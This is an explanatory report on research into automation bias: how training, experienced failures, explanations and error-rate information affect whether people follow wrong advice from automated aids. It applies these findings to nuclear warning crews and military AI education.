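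One group of students learned that they could check the aid against these instruments, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.8 of the six wrong instructions, the second followed 3.3, and the third followed 2.6. Only the lesson about errors made a statistically significant difference. Even the students who received it followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced errors of omission.

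Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, which is discouraging for warning centers that count on colleagues to catch each other's mistakes. But the second student in each crew also had multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with no other task might have helped.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, the lesson reduced errors of commission by about a third, which is consistent with the review's conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. Skitka did not retest the students later, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasted.

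### Letting trainees experience failures

Experiencing a failure can have a stronger effect than hearing about one, but it may not protect against other kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults during training.

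When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced misses. By the second miss, the two groups did about equally well, because everyone had now experienced one. When the aid then gave a false diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, and those who had experienced misses before the test did no better than the others.

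Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave false diagnoses. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. A warning crew that had practiced only with false alarms might therefore still overlook a real launch that the software missed.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how long the benefit lasts by giving 88 engineering students a similar task. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

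| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Nearly all of the large benefit in the totals came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by only one student. Manzey and colleagues emphasize a more encouraging result from the longer sessions, where students who had seen a failure kept checking about 97% of the necessary readings even as their trust in the aid recovered, compared with 92% for the others. So the habit of checking lasted about two hours, but the experiment is weak evidence that it still prevented errors by then. A warning crew might see software classify thousands of harmless events correctly between failures, rather than 20.

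Checking the readings did not always help, either. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had also looked at all the necessary data. A log showing that an officer opened the radar display would therefore not prove that the officer took in the information on it.

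### Accountability and practice without the system

Accountability has reduced automation errors more clearly among students than among professionals. Students who had to justify the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. But *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports no significant effect from similar demands on pilots of highly automated aircraft. This may be because the pilots already felt responsible for the flight. Nuclear officers are probably more like the pilots in this respect, so another formal reminder of their responsibility might add little.

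Working without the software is meant instead to preserve the skills an officer needs to notice a mistake or take over. In their first experiment, with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared manual work with three aids that automated different amounts of the task. Students who still did the repairs themselves improved at controlling the system by hand, but those whose aid carried out the repairs did not. All the groups kept getting better at diagnosing faults.

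This suggests that crews and planners should practice the specific steps the software performs for them. But the experiment lasted only hours, and Manzey and colleagues warn that it may underestimate how much skill people lose over months or years. It also did not test whether manual practice makes people less likely to follow wrong advice.

The evidence is mixed. In the nine-country study, people with perfect practice scores switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. The best performers also paid more attention to whether the AI had been well tested. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that skill at the questions did not predict skill at using the AI, and that some strong teams ignored good advice.

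### Judging first and seeing the evidence

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), designers can reduce over-reliance in two main ways. They can encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves, or help them understand how reliable the system is.

The first approach includes asking officers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. The record would later show whether the officer and the software had reached the same conclusion independently. Every participant in both aircraft studies answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the studies cannot show how much this helps. But people might have followed the AI more often if they had seen its answer at the start.

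Answering first may also make people defend a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams whose wrong answer matched one AI's missed correct advice 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% of opportunities overall. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, but did so more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. An officer might also give up a correct judgment because two warning systems agreed, even if both had the same fault.

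Telling users a system's error rate can make their decisions more consistent. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an automated detector. Those who knew its false-alarm rate trusted it more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same whether that rate was low or high. Feedback on users' own performance may not be enough to correct their trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, users received such feedback immediately, but their trust did not follow changes in the automated system's reliability.

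A nuclear command could measure how often its software wrongly flags harmless events and show the crew that rate. The display should also make clear that the software's confidence score is not the chance of an attack.

### When explanations make things worse

Explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it, according to research that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes. For example, a missile alert could come with the explanation that the heat pattern resembles that of a known missile. This may sound convincing, but it gives the officer little to check. A link to the radar track for the same time and place would be more useful, if the officer had time to open it.

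In *AI Knows Best* (2025), tutors and online workers judged tutoring questions with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, every group that saw its suggestions made more mistakes than the group without AI, whether or not the suggestions came with highlighted text or reasoning. When participants saw only the AI's label, the tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the online workers on 76%. When the AI's reasoning was the only explanation, the tutors did not do significantly better than the online workers.

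Kahn and colleagues, drawing on Romeo and Conti's review, write that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* suggests one reason. The features that made an explanation convincing differed from those that predicted a correct answer. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made officers less reluctant to accept AI advice, which helps only if the advice is right.

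### Why both errors need measuring

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A course that tests trainees only on incorrect advice cannot show whether they have learned to do this, because someone who rejects all advice will get a perfect score.

Suppose an AI gives a crew 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The invented figures below compare two possible results of training, assuming that the crew makes an error whenever it follows wrong advice or rejects right advice.

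| Crew | Right advice (80) | Wrong advice (20) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Follows 76, rejects 4 | Follows 12, rejects 8 | 16 |
| After becoming suspicious of all AI advice | Follows 56, rejects 24 | Follows 4, rejects 16 | 28 |
| After learning to recognize bad advice | Follows 74, rejects 6 | Follows 4, rejects 16 | 10 |

Both kinds of training reduce errors of commission from 12 to 4. But the suspicious crew makes more mistakes overall than before training, because it now rejects so much good advice. In nuclear warning, even the total number of errors would be an inadequate measure, because rejecting a correct attack warning and accepting a false one have very different consequences.

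Too much suspicion is a realistic risk because people often underestimate imperfect automation, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes. In another of Skitka's experiments, students thought an aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed nearly four of its six wrong instructions on average. Lowering their opinion of the aid further might have led them to reject good advice without making them check the bad advice. The aid was useful overall, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

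### West Point's AI education

Kahn and colleagues report that all West Point cadets learn to work with AI and other computing tools, and can progress from basic concepts to applied skills. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield."

The researchers compared cadets with the public but did not test anyone before and after a course, so they did not evaluate this program. A fairer test would randomly assign some cadets to take the course before the aircraft task and others to take it afterward. Repeating the task months later would show whether any benefit lasted. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective," which is a reasonable reading if it is taken only as a possibility.

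Kahn and colleagues conclude that militaries may need different methods to address automation bias and algorithm aversion. They recommend similar experiments with noncommissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

### What nuclear exercises would need to teach

Nuclear crews have to learn about attacks almost entirely from exercises, which can mislead them about how often an AI flag means a real attack. Attacks are probably far more common in exercises than on duty, because crews cannot practice responding to an attack unless the exercise includes one. As in the earlier base-rate example, a flag that is nearly always right in these exercises could be a false alarm most of the time on duty. Crews would also need many sessions without an attack, or at least clear instruction that exercises overstate how often attacks happen.

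Bahner's results suggest that exercises should include every important kind of failure, such as false alarms, missed launches and real missiles that the software assigns to the wrong country. The exercises should also include correct warnings that look doubtful at first, so that crews do not assume a surprising output is always a software fault. Patriot crews, by contrast, learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

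The false alarm of November 1979, when test data entered the live warning system, is a strong reason to use separate equipment for simulated failures meant to keep crews alert between exercises. But if crews know that simulated failures occur only on the training equipment, they may check carefully there and relax on duty.

Planning staffs have more time, so they could practice checking AI-generated options against the source data. Examiners who plant errors in some of these options should also record how often the staff reject sound ones.

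Researchers have begun to try bias warnings in simulated nuclear crises. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a European workshop whose participants included former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers. Groups went through the same crisis three times, first without disruptive technologies, then with AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with added alerts showing where bias might affect their decisions. Participants tended to accept AI output that supported their views and dismiss output that contradicted them.

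The workshop could not separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of practice, because every group saw the alerts last, after two rounds with the same scenario. But the selective trust participants showed would be a problem for any training that simply made officers more skeptical. An officer who already expected an attack might doubt the software only when its output suggested otherwise.
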